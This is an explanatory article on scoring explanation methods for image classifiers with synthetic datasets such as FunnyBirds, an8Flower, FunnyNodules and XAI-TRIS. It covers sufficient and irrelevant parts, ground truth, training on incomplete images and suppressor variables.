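# Scoring explanations of image classifiers with synthetic images whose sufficient and irrelevant parts are known

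## What these benchmarks measure and why they use artificial images

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species or the labels "tumor" and "healthy". Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develop methods intended to show why a classifier gave its answer, most often by marking the regions of the picture that decided it. The many existing methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Choosing between them requires knowing which regions actually decided the prediction, and nobody knows this for ordinary photographs.

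Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem by using artificial images. Their designers assemble each image from separate parts under rules they wrote, so they know which parts identify the class. They can also redraw an image without any given part and see how the classifier responds. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, and uses them to score 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method.

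### From pixels to a heatmap

Given a photograph of a flamingo, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class on its list, say 9.1 for flamingo, 6.4 for spoonbill and −2 for crow. It then rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one, here about 94 per cent for flamingo and 6 per cent for spoonbill, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Evaluators often prefer to track the logit because it can still change visibly when the probability is close to 100 per cent.

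In these benchmarks, an explanation is any output that marks which regions of the image decided the prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines the word more widely, to include decision trees and written sentences. The most common form for images is the attribution map, which gives every pixel a number for its contribution to the prediction and usually appears as a heatmap. For the flamingo, the map might highlight the bent beak and the pink wing and leave the water dark. Such a map looks convincing, but that is weak evidence that it is correct.

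### Why photographs have no answer key

The right explanation depends on the model as well as the image. If nearly all the flamingos in the training photographs stood in water, the classifier may be relying on the water. A heatmap that highlights the water would then be correct, but a person checking it by eye would mark it wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. If every X-ray that shows a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom, the model will learn to detect the cross, and a user who sees a heatmap centered on it will reject an accurate explanation.

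Asking people to outline the important region by hand does not help, because they outline what they would have used themselves, which may differ from what the classifier used. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that when a heatmap looks odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method or the classifier failed. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead. Nauta and colleagues repeat a warning by Adebayo and co-authors that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter with no access to the classifier. Even so, of the 312 papers in their review that introduced an XAI method, a third gave only hand-picked examples as evidence that it worked.

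When nobody knows which pixels a classifier relied on, evaluators usually test an explanation by deleting pixels and measuring how the classifier's score changes. If the explanation has found the pixels that matter, blacking them out should lower the score for the class, and blacking out the rest should change it little. But a photograph with black holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, and a network can behave erratically on unfamiliar input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumor flips the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. Masking more of the scans moved predictions consistently towards "healthy". An evaluator relying on the drop in score would conclude that the blacked-out patches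 were important.

Other ways of hiding pixels have related problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) makes the same criticism of blurring and of filling the gap with an average color. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but the new content may also affect the classifier's output. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules this method out for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, because it adds the traces they look for. Retraining the network on images with missing pixels makes such images familiar to it, but, as Nauta and colleagues note, the evaluator is then no longer testing explanations of the original model. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias with a linear correction to the model's outputs that takes little compute, though the evaluator still has to argue that the remaining bias is small.

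Deletion scores would have another weakness even if the holes were harmless. Average Drop, a popular score, multiplies the picture by the map, so that only the highlighted regions remain, and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A map that highlights everything leaves the picture unchanged and gets the best possible score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a nearly uniform map, with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels, on 1,000 photographs and four networks. It did about as well as real explanation methods on Average Drop, and it also did well on a composite score meant to penalize such tricks. It did poorly on scores that use a more careful deletion procedure, which compares removing the most important pixels with removing the least important.

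Synthetic images avoid the holes left by cutting parts out of an image. When the program leaves out a beak, it renders a complete picture of a bird without one. Hesse and colleagues also include birds with missing parts in the training set, so the classifier has been trained on similar pictures. A second score is needed to keep explanations from scoring well by highlighting everything.

### What to include and what to leave out

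An evaluator who knows the parts of an image can check whether an explanation includes what the model needs to reach its answer and whether it leaves out what the model ignores. Hesse and colleagues compare these two checks to recall and precision, the standard measures of a search engine. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. A search that returns every document has perfect recall but is useless. Similarly, an explanation that marks the whole image includes everything the model needs, and one that marks nothing includes nothing the model ignores. Neither explanation is informative, but an evaluator needs both scores to detect this.

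In FunnyBirds, a sufficient part set is a set of parts that is enough to identify the class under the dataset's rules. The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) measures the share of these parts that an explanation includes. Distractibility measures the share of irrelevant parts that the explanation leaves out, so a higher score is better, despite the name.

The comparison with precision is looser than the one with recall. Precision divides by the number of items an explanation names, whereas distractibility divides by the number of irrelevant items in the scene, as statisticians do when they calculate specificity. If a scene has twenty irrelevant items and an explanation names two of them along with two parts the model needs, its precision is 50 per cent and its distractibility score is 90 per cent. An imprecise explanation can therefore score well on distractibility when the scene contains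 many irrelevant items.

### Two meanings of ground truth

Both scores compare an explanation with the truth about which parts of an image matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. The data ground truth is the set of parts that determine the label under the rules that generated the images. The model ground truth is the set of parts that the trained model relies on, whether or not it has learned the intended rule. An explanation method is meant to describe the model, so the model ground truth is the proper standard, but the benchmark designers specify only the data ground truth.

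*OpenXAI* (2022) gives an example of how the data ground truth and the model ground truth can differ. The labels in a synthetic dataset depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on these data may use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly reports C and D will then score badly when compared with A and B. In an image benchmark, a red beak might define one species of bird, but the designers might accidentally give every red-beaked bird a striped tail as well. A network that uses only the tails would then classify every test image correctly. The data ground truth would be the beak and the model ground truth the tail, but the network's accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

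Papers differ on how much this threatens synthetic benchmarks. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that a network may not use the features that the designers tied to the labels. *XAI-Units* (2025) goes further and treats answer keys from synthetic data as trustworthy only when the model is also handcrafted, meaning that the evaluator set its workings directly. This makes the answer key reliable, but the test then uses a network that nobody trained, while explanation methods are meant for trained ones.

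Domeniconi and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to prevent the unwanted correlations. They place geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and draw the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool, so the background carries no information about the class. Their networks reach about 99 per cent accuracy on test images, from which they infer that the decision must rest on the shape. This is a good argument for treating the background as irrelevant, but it is weaker on which pixels of the shape count, because a network might recognize a triangle from a single corner.

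Hesse and colleagues also measure a part's effect directly by removing it, rendering the image again, running the model and recording how far the logit for the class falls. This intervention tests the model's own behavior, including any shortcuts it uses. The complete causal account of a network is the network itself, which is too complex for anyone to understand, so they use an approximation. For instance, their importance scores for single parts assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, and they acknowledge that the real model may not work that way.

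The two FunnyBirds scores get their ground truth from different sources. The CSDC takes its sufficient part sets from the dataset's rules, so it tests an explanation fairly only if the model follows those rules. Distractibility takes its irrelevant parts from interventions on the model. If a network has learned to use the tail as a shortcut, the CSDC may penalize a faithful explanation, while distractibility's list of irrelevant parts still reflects what the network does.

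### Where the two scores come from

Researchers tested explanations on synthetic data before the practice had a name. Oramas and co-authors, for example, generated pictures of flowers in which only the color of a certain region separated the classes, then checked whether their explanations highlighted that region. Nauta and colleagues later named this kind of test the "controlled synthetic data check". They selected 361 papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, then grouped and named the quantitative tests they found. They listed 18 papers under this check, which they describe broadly as building a dataset such that the model should follow a particular line of reasoning, then seeing whether the explanation shows the same reasoning.

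They require that an evaluator be able to reasonably assume the model has learned the intended reasoning. Since nobody can confirm this by looking inside the model, they recommend reporting its accuracy or running other checks on its output. The tail-reading network above would pass the accuracy check, so the other checks deserve more weight than the recommendation gives them.

Nauta and colleagues classified each test by which of twelve qualities it can measure. They put the controlled synthetic data check mainly under correctness, which they describe as "nothing but the truth". They also put it under coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or expect, and under completeness with respect to the model's reasoning ("the whole truth"). For this check, completeness covers only which features separate the classes, not how the model combines them. Hesse and colleagues, who adopted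 the check's name a year later, put it under completeness alone.

The difference comes from how Hesse and colleagues turned a general procedure into a number. An evaluator could compare an explanation with the known answer in many ways, some of which penalize extra parts. The FunnyBirds version counts only how much of a sufficient part set the explanation covers, so omitting parts of that set can lower the score, but naming additional parts never does. Hesse and colleagues saw that over-complete explanations would do well on it, so they introduced distractibility, a new score for over-completeness, in the same 2023 paper.

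More recent classification has moved away from the split. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources and condensed more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground truth that comes with the dataset. In 69 of those references, the ground truth comes from human annotation. Dembinsky and colleagues treat this as a test of plausibility, meaning whether the explanation matches human expectations. The other 50, including FunnyBirds, use synthetic data. These can test fidelity, meaning whether the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, provided that the way the data were made leaves only one valid rationale. The reviewers concede that synthetic datasets do not always meet this condition. FunnyBirds allows for this by accepting any of several sufficient sets of parts.

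Fidelity in this scheme combines correctness and completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits a key feature or adds irrelevant ones, and that the two faults are hard to measure separately. This is probably true for photographs, but when images have removable parts, evaluators can count omissions and additions separately. Separate counts are useful because a method that misses parts needs a different fix from one that marks too many. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues also place these tests in the most restrictive category, for metrics that need specially prepared data or models. They advise that the tests suit researchers comparing explanation methods better than practitioners who must judge one explanation in a fixed application.

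## Designing images with known sufficient and irrelevant parts

An evaluator building such a dataset has to decide what the parts are, how many versions of each to draw, which combinations become classes, what else appears in the scene, and what the image looks like after a part is removed. These decisions determine which parts can identify a class and which carry no information about it, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. FunnyBirds is a useful example because Hesse and colleagues gave reasons for most of their choices.

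### Choosing the parts

FunnyBirds was inspired by CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that explanation researchers often use. Hesse and colleagues start from the idea that people recognize a bird by features they can name, such as a curved beak or pink wings, and give their reasons in the same terms. They therefore chose the smallest parts that can be named with a single existing word and that attach to the bird's body, which are the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They couldn't use a claw as a part because it would hang in the air once the program removed the foot.

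For the same reason, the program never removes the body. Without it, the other parts would float in space. All the species share one neutral body, so it carries no information about the class. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who extend the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data, count the body as a sixth part.

Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one takes away evidence without producing a complete bird of another species. If one species had no tail but otherwise matched a species that had one, removing the tail from the second bird would produce a perfect example of the first, and a classifier would be right to change its answer. Classifications of a tailless species would also be awkward to explain, because the missing tail would help to identify the species but a heatmap would have no tail to highlight.

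### Variants and classes

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings by hand, varying the shape, the color or both. That makes 26 models, which is why *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a later paper that uses the dataset, describes it as built from 26 bird parts. A species combines one variant of each part, so 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 species are possible. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 at random.

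The number of species sampled strongly affects which parts are sufficient to identify a bird. If all 2,592 combinations were classes, every species would have a neighbor that differed only in its beak, another that differed only in its tail, and so on, so a viewer would need all five parts to name any species. If there were only two species and they differed in every part, any single part would be enough. With 50 species, a few parts are usually enough, and usually more than one set of parts will work.

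The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, which is about 1,000 training images and 10 test images per species. The test set is small because each explanation method has to process every test image, and some methods are slow. Hesse and colleagues estimate that RISE, which covers an image with hundreds of random masks, would take about 50 hours to explain 2,500 images on one high-end graphics processor.

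### The scene and the removal of a part

Hesse and colleagues modeled the parts in Blender, a 3D design program, and rendered the 3D scenes with the JavaScript library Three.js, using cartoon-style shading and a light source that casts shadows. Their program starts with the bare body, attaches the parts of the chosen species, adds background objects at random, and varies the lighting and viewpoint.

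The program picks the background objects without regard to the species, much as Domeniconi and colleagues do with their *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Because the objects are separate, unlike the parts of a whole picture, the evaluator can remove them one at a time and check whether an explanation included any that made no difference. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured bird parts and photographic backgrounds, but they kept the simpler scenes because the networks learned to ignore these distractions and the results hardly changed.

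Random viewpoints make the task more realistic, but they can hide a part behind the body. The sufficient sets come from the table of species, which lists a tail for every bird, even when the tail isn't visible in the image. A classifier can't use a hidden tail, so an explanation that leaves it out is correct. The renderer labels every pixel with the part or object it shows, so an evaluator designing a similar dataset could find and exclude images with hidden parts.

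When the program renders a scene again without one of its parts, whatever that part was hiding comes into view. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and for these they use a simpler rule that sets all the pixels of the removed part to the background value. Taken literally, this rule leaves a hole in the head when the part is an eye. Removing eyes that lie inside the outline of the head wouldn't change a real silhouette, so the correct effect on the classifier's score is zero. Any change in the score would come from the hole, an artifact that rendering the scene again was supposed to prevent.

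### Computing the sufficient sets

The table of classes determines the sufficient sets, without reference to any classifier. A set of parts is sufficient for a class if every other class differs from that class in at least one of those parts. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one part makes it insufficient.

A computer can find these sets by brute force. Each species has five parts, which form 31 non-empty subsets, and each subset has to be compared with the 49 other species. This comes to about 76,000 comparisons for the whole dataset. The program checks single parts first, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains one it has already accepted, so the sets it accepts are the minimal ones.

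The main text of the FunnyBirds paper refers only to sufficient sets, but an illustration in its supplement labels them as minimal, and *ConEx* (2026), a later paper that uses the same scores, defines them that way. The sets need to be minimal because adding a useless part to a sufficient set gives another sufficient set. If these larger sets were counted, an explanation could get credit for including the useless part.

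A toy dataset with four classes illustrates the calculation. Each number in the table identifies a variant, so two classes with a 1 under "Beak" have the same beak.

| Class | Beak | Tail | Wings | Eyes | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A bird of class 1 has the same beak as class 2, the same wings as class 3 and the same tail as class 4, so none of these parts alone is sufficient to identify its class. Any two of them are sufficient, because each other class shares only one of the three with class 1. For example, the beak rules out classes 3 and 4, and the tail rules out class 2. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {beak, tail}, {beak, wings} and {tail, wings}. Eyes and feet are the same in every class, so they carry no information about the class and belong to none of these sets.

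The other three classes have the same minimal sets, since any two classes in the table agree on exactly one of the three informative parts. If the program removes the beak from a bird of class 1, the tail and wings still identify it, so a classifier that has learned to use all three parts may lose very little confidence. If the logit falls by less than 5 per cent, the beak passes the test for an irrelevant part, even though it belongs to two of the three minimal sufficient sets. Whether this happens depends on the trained model, so it cannot be determined from the table of classes.

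Sufficient sets also depend on the whole list of classes. Suppose the evaluator adds a fifth class with beak 1, tail 1 and wings 2. It differs from class 1 only in its wings, so {beak, tail} no longer identifies class 1. The remaining minimal sets for class 1 are {beak, wings} and {tail, wings}. The new class needs all three parts, because classes 1, 2 and 4 each differ from it in only one part. An evaluator who adds or drops a class must recompute all the sets.

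The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the sufficient sets in FunnyBirds. In a random draw of 50 species from 2,592, the chance that a given bird's tail is unique to its species is only about 0.3 per cent, even though the tail has the most variants. Tail and wings together are sufficient for about 40 per cent of species on average, and adding the beak raises this to about 81 per cent. About ten pairs of species should differ in only one part. For both species in such a pair, that part belongs to every sufficient set, so a faithful explanation of a model that follows the rules must include it.

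These figures assume that a viewer can tell all the variants apart, which depends on what the image preserves. When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to silhouettes, some species that had differed only in color became identical, and 47 of the 50 remained distinguishable. Even for those species, a set of parts that was sufficient in color may not be sufficient in silhouette, because one species' red wings can have the same outline as another's blue wings. Even in full color, a sufficient set specifies only parts, so an explanation that marks the wings gets the same credit whether the classifier recognizes them by shape or by color.

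### Checking the images

An answer key is of little use if the images don't match the table of classes. Hesse and colleagues checked whether the birds contain enough information about the class and whether the rest of the image contains too much.

A human expert classified 487 of the 500 test images correctly (97.4 per cent). The species are therefore distinguishable by eye in nearly every image, despite the changes in light and viewpoint. This result comes from one person, and parts hidden from the camera may account for some of the 13 errors.

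For the second check, they removed all five parts, leaving the bare body in its scene, and found that these pictures could be classified no better than by random guessing, which is right 2 per cent of the time with 50 species. Higher accuracy would have meant that something in the background, lighting or viewpoint revealed the species.

The strength of this evidence depends on which classifier was used. The benchmark's networks are trained on some birds with missing parts, including completely bare ones, and the training procedure treats all 50 species as equally correct for a bare bird. This trains a network to guess on bare birds even if the background contains a clue. A stricter check would train a separate network only on bare birds, labeled with their original species, and test whether its accuracy could exceed 2 per cent. The random placement of the objects in FunnyBirds is already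 a good reason to expect that it could not. The stricter check would be more useful for datasets with complicated backgrounds, where a clue could go unnoticed.

Neither check tests whether one bird part helps predict another. Fifty species include only a small fraction of the possible combinations of parts, so some beaks will occur more often with certain tails by chance. In the toy dataset, the beak and tail together determine the wings.

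### Flowers and lung nodules

Earlier designs had simpler rules. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) presented an8Flower, a dataset of computer-drawn flowers that they believed was the first made for testing visual explanations. They rendered a 3D model of a plant from 40 angles for each class, then cropped and rotated the results to get 1,000 images per class. In the basic version, six classes differ only in the color of the flower, so the flower is the only sufficient part and everything else is irrelevant. A second version has twelve classes, with the same six colors appearing on either the flower or the stem, so the classifier needs both the color and its location.

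Each image comes with a mask that covers the informative region. To score a heatmap, Oramas and colleagues keep the pixels above a threshold and divide the area they share with the mask by the total area that the two cover. The score falls both when the heatmap misses some of the flower and when it includes some of the stem, so a low score does not distinguish these errors. A heatmap must also cover the whole flower to get a full score, although a small patch of petal is enough to reveal the color. FunnyBirds penalizes partial coverage less because it counts parts, and an explanation can identify a part without covering all of it.

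The flower benchmark has no procedure for removing a part and running the model again, so it defines correct explanations entirely by the rules of the dataset, which a network may not follow. In a third version, one class has small balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem. A network could classify every image correctly by looking only for balls, but the mask would still mark the thorns as the correct explanation for the second class. Removing the thorns and running the model again would reveal this directly. FunnyBirds reduces the problem by giving every species a version of every part.

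Some image features cannot be cut out. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generate gray, roughly elliptical shapes that resemble lung nodules, the small spots that radiologists examine for signs of cancer. Six attributes control each shape: roundness, spikes around the edge, sharpness of the edge, size, brightness, and whether it has a textured area inside. The first five each have a scale from 1 to 5. A rule turns the attributes into a grade from 1 to 5, which is the class, and the evaluator can rewrite the rule, change the attributes or add a background.

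This flexibility allows rules in which attributes interact. In the version that Gallée and colleagues test, an oval nodule gains two points if it has no internal texture and loses two if it has some. For a round nodule the effect is reversed. Roundness alone therefore does not determine whether the score goes up or down, so a sufficient set must include both roundness and texture. A nodule of middling roundness gets no adjustment, so its texture does not affect this part of the rule. Sufficiency needs a slightly broader definition here than for the birds. A set of attributes is sufficient for an image if no change to the other attributes could alter its grade. The sufficient sets can differ between images of the same class, whereas in FunnyBirds they are the same for every bird of a species.

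The default rule uses all six attributes, so only the random rotation and the background noise are irrelevant. An evaluator can make an attribute irrelevant by leaving it out of the rule. Attributes cannot be removed from the image itself, because every shape has some degree of roundness, for example. Gallée and colleagues instead change one attribute at a time and keep everything else fixed, including the random noise. For one network, HierViT, raising the spikes from the lowest to the highest setting increased the predicted grade by 1.63 on average, compared with 1.4 under the true rule.

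The same procedure showed that the tested models mishandled the interacting attributes, following the roundness rule when the internal texture was absent but not when it was present. Yet with 1,800 training images, all five models in the study scored 95 per cent or higher on the overall grade. That measure accepts any prediction within one grade of the truth, so a model can score well even if the rule it has learned is partly wrong.

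Attributes are harder to score with heatmaps than parts are. FunnyNodules provides a mask for each attribute, such as the spikes for spikiness and a ring along the border for edge sharpness, but these masks overlap, unlike masks for parts such as a beak and a tail. Gallée and colleagues assume that size and brightness involve the entire nodule, so a heatmap that highlights the whole nodule is consistent with either attribute and also covers the texture inside.

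## Training the model and checking which parts it uses

The table of classes shows which parts could identify a bird, but a network may not use those parts as the designers expected. Training affects which parts the network relies on and how it responds when one is missing, so evaluators have to examine the trained model before they score explanations of it.

### Training on incomplete birds

Hesse and colleagues start every network from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and continue training on their 50,000 bird images. In half of these images, they remove between zero and five parts at random. If each number is equally likely, about 42 per cent of the training images lack at least one part, including about 8 per cent that lack all five.

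A bird with missing parts may match several species, so the training procedure treats every species that has all the remaining parts as correct. It computes the cross-entropy for each of these species, a standard penalty that grows as the network gives the species a lower probability, and averages the results. If *k* species match, this average is lowest when the network gives each of them a probability of 1/*k*.

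In the four-class toy dataset, a class 1 bird without its beak still has a target of 100 per cent for class 1, because only that class combines tail 1 with wings 1. If the tail is also missing, the wings fit classes 1 and 3, so the target is 50 per cent for each. If the wings are missing too, all four classes fit and each gets 25 per cent.

After this training, if the score drops when a beak is removed, the cause is probably the missing evidence rather than the image being unfamiliar. Background objects need no special treatment because they already vary at random from image to image.

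An experiment in *AttributionLab* shows how much unfamiliar input can distort an evaluation. It uses networks with hand-set weights, so the correct explanation is known. One version ignores colors that are not in its training images, and another reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. The experimenters ranked explanation methods by their agreement with the correct explanation, and again by Insertion, a score computed by adding pixels to an image in order of their supposed importance. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.42 for the first version and 0.02 for the second.

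The FunnyBirds recipe trains the model for the test. This is a drawback because networks in ordinary use have rarely had such training and may behave differently.

Once a network trained only on complete birds can classify them from one set of parts, further training does little to make it use others. In the toy dataset, it could classify every bird from the beak and tail. The FunnyBirds training recipe discourages this by removing the tails from some birds, so that the network must use the wings. Networks trained this way probably rely on more parts than ordinary ones do, so an explanation method's FunnyBirds score may not predict how well it explains ordinary networks.

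The recipe also familiarizes the network only with the removals the evaluator uses. The network has not trained on masked birds, so if RISE scores badly, this may be partly because of its random masks.

### Accuracy and background independence

Hesse and colleagues report two measures of the model alongside the scores for its explanations. The first is ordinary accuracy on the *N* test images:

A = (number of images classified correctly) / *N*

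This exposes models that are easy to explain only because they are too simple to do the task. The extreme case is a network that always gives the same answer.

The second measure, background independence, exposes models that respond to the whole image. For such a model, a heatmap that highlighted everything would be correct, and the benchmark could not distinguish a good explanation method from a useless one. The evaluator removes each background object in turn and counts it as unimportant if the logit for the class falls by less than 5 per cent. Where *f*(*x*) is the logit for the original image and *B* is the average number of background objects per image:

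BI = (number of objects for which *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the object) < 0.05 × |*f*(*x*)|) / (*N* × *B*)

For instance, if the logit is 20, an object counts as unimportant when removing it raises the logit or lowers it by less than 1. This cutoff is a convention.

Most of the networks score high on both measures. Accuracy ranges from 94 to 100 per cent after rounding, although these figures may be slightly high because Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and kept the run that did better on the test set. ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing patches of it with stored examples, has the lowest accuracy. Background independence is at least 0.99 for every network except the B-cos network, which scores 0.87. The B-cos network is designed to make its decisions easier to explain. In a scene with 20 background objects, a score of 0.87 would mean that two or three of them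 affected the result.

The test for background independence removes separate objects one at a time. It does not check whether the network responds to the lighting or to the overall amount of clutter. A network could also respond weakly to every object without any single response reaching the cutoff.

FunnyBirds sets no minimum score for either measure, but it leaves misclassified images out of the controlled synthetic data check. If a network misclassifies a bird, there is no reason to expect that it used a set of parts that identifies the correct class. This rule removes about 30 of the 500 test images for ProtoPNet and at most about ten for most of the other networks.

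### What high accuracy shows

Hesse and colleagues argue that a model with an accuracy close to 100 per cent must use at least one sufficient set of parts. This is a good argument if the rest of the scene contains no clue to the species. A network that used only an insufficient set would have the same evidence for at least two species, so it would sometimes confuse them. But accuracy does not show which sufficient set the network uses, whether it uses the same one for every image, or whether it also responds to other parts.

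Many synthetic benchmarks mark one fixed region as the correct explanation, so they rely on the stronger assumption that an accurate network uses all of that region and nothing else. This assumption fails in a small experiment in *AttributionLab*.

The dataset had two classes with one image each. The first image showed a rectangle in the center and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The second showed a round object in the center and another at the lower right edge. The designers counted both objects in each image as the correct explanation. A network trained on the two images classified both correctly. The experimenters then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified the edge objects with 100 per cent accuracy, but it classified the central objects with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing.

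They concluded that the network had completely ignored the center. That is a strong conclusion to draw from classifying only two central objects, because the network may have responded to them too weakly to change its answer. A network trained on two images also has unusually little need to learn every feature. It could have told them apart by the position of the edge object without recognizing any shapes. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using every designed feature.

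The experiment is consistent with the weaker claim by Hesse and colleagues, because each edge object identifies its class and so is a sufficient set on its own by the FunnyBirds definition. The result is, however, a problem for benchmarks that would penalize an explanation for leaving out the center.

*AttributionLab* relates the result to the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect", in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes a synthetic dataset whose key marks a feature as irrelevant for one cluster of points. The trained network uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbors, so an accurate explanation of the network would get a poor score.

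### Features that help without predicting the label

A network may also use more than the designers intended, even if they have removed every clue to the label from the background. A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of background pixels that reveal the lighting in a photograph. The lighting is unrelated to the class, but a classifier can use it to correct the object's brightness.

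*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reduces the idea to two features. The first is the sum of a signal *s* and a disturbance *d*, and the second is *d* alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers *s* exactly. In the following example, the class determines *s*, and *d* is the lighting.

| Class | Signal *s* | Lighting *d* | Object pixel (*s* + *d*) | Background pixel (*d*) | Difference |
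|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| A | +1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The background pixel is useless by itself, because the values 3 and 5 are equally common in both classes. The object pixel is better but still ambiguous, since a value of 4 could mean class A in dim light or class B in bright light. If the four cases are equally common, a classifier that uses only the object pixel can be right at most 75 per cent of the time, while one that subtracts the background pixel from the object pixel is always right.

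The background pixel becomes informative once the object pixel is known. Among images with an object pixel of 4, a background of 3 means class A and a background of 5 means class B. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this through the causal structure of the data. The class and the lighting are independent, but both affect the object pixel, so knowing its value makes them dependent, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

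The effect also occurs when the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) derives the best linear classifier for this case. If the informative feature has a weight of 1, the suppressor has a weight of −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂, where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are about equal in size and opposite in sign.

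Explanation methods often mark suppressors as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that most of the popular methods it analyzes give the suppressor some importance in a simple two-feature problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported the same tendency in simulations with a range of methods.

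Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure. They hold that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, because otherwise people will draw false conclusions from the explanation. For example, a model may use age to adjust for the normal rise in blood pressure over a lifetime when predicting a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. A doctor who sees age marked as important may wrongly infer that older patients are at greater risk.

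This danger is real even when the explanation describes the model correctly. In the first row of the table, changing only the background pixel from 3 to 5 moves the difference from +1 to −1 and flips the prediction from A to B, so an explanation of what the classifier responds to should include that pixel. The doctor is wrong to treat that explanation as a finding about the disease.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature, and the table shows why. If the evaluator changes the lighting and renders the scene again instead of editing one pixel, both pixels change by the same amount and the prediction stays the same. The classifier depends on the background pixel but not on the lighting that the pixel records, so an evaluator has to specify which of these the intervention changes.

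Testing each feature separately for an association with the label can also miss relevant features. As *cc-Shapley* points out, two features can determine the label together even though neither predicts it alone. For example, if the class depends on whether two shapes have the same or opposite brightness, the brightness of one shape doesn't predict the class, so this test would dismiss both brightnesses as irrelevant.

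### Suppressors in XAI-TRIS and FunnyBirds

Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS to study suppressors in images. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest of the four tasks, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In the task that is hardest to analyze pixel by pixel, both shapes are always present and the class depends on whether their brightness has the same sign. To cover this case, they count a feature as important if it is associated with the label "by construction", even if the feature alone has no association with the label.

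The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a gray photograph. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so the pixels around a shape can't be used to estimate the noise on it. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar. A classifier can then use the pixels beside the shape to estimate and subtract the noise on it, which makes those background pixels suppressors.

The classifiers seem to have benefited from smoothed noise. On the simplest task, three types of model reached about 88 to 90 per cent accuracy with white noise and 99.9 or 100 per cent with smoothed noise, even though the shapes had less weight in the images when the noise was smoothed.

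Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods, using only images that the models had classified correctly, as FunnyBirds did. But they required the models to reach only 80 per cent accuracy on the two-class tasks. In most cases, the explanations scored worse on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise. When the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed background, a simple edge detector scored better than nearly all the explanation methods.

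In these results, the heatmaps often spread beyond the shapes, but they may still represent the models accurately, because the answer key marks only shape pixels. If a network uses the surrounding pixels to subtract noise, an accurate heatmap will include those pixels and score lower. The edge detector scores well because it finds the shapes, even though it doesn't describe the network's decision.

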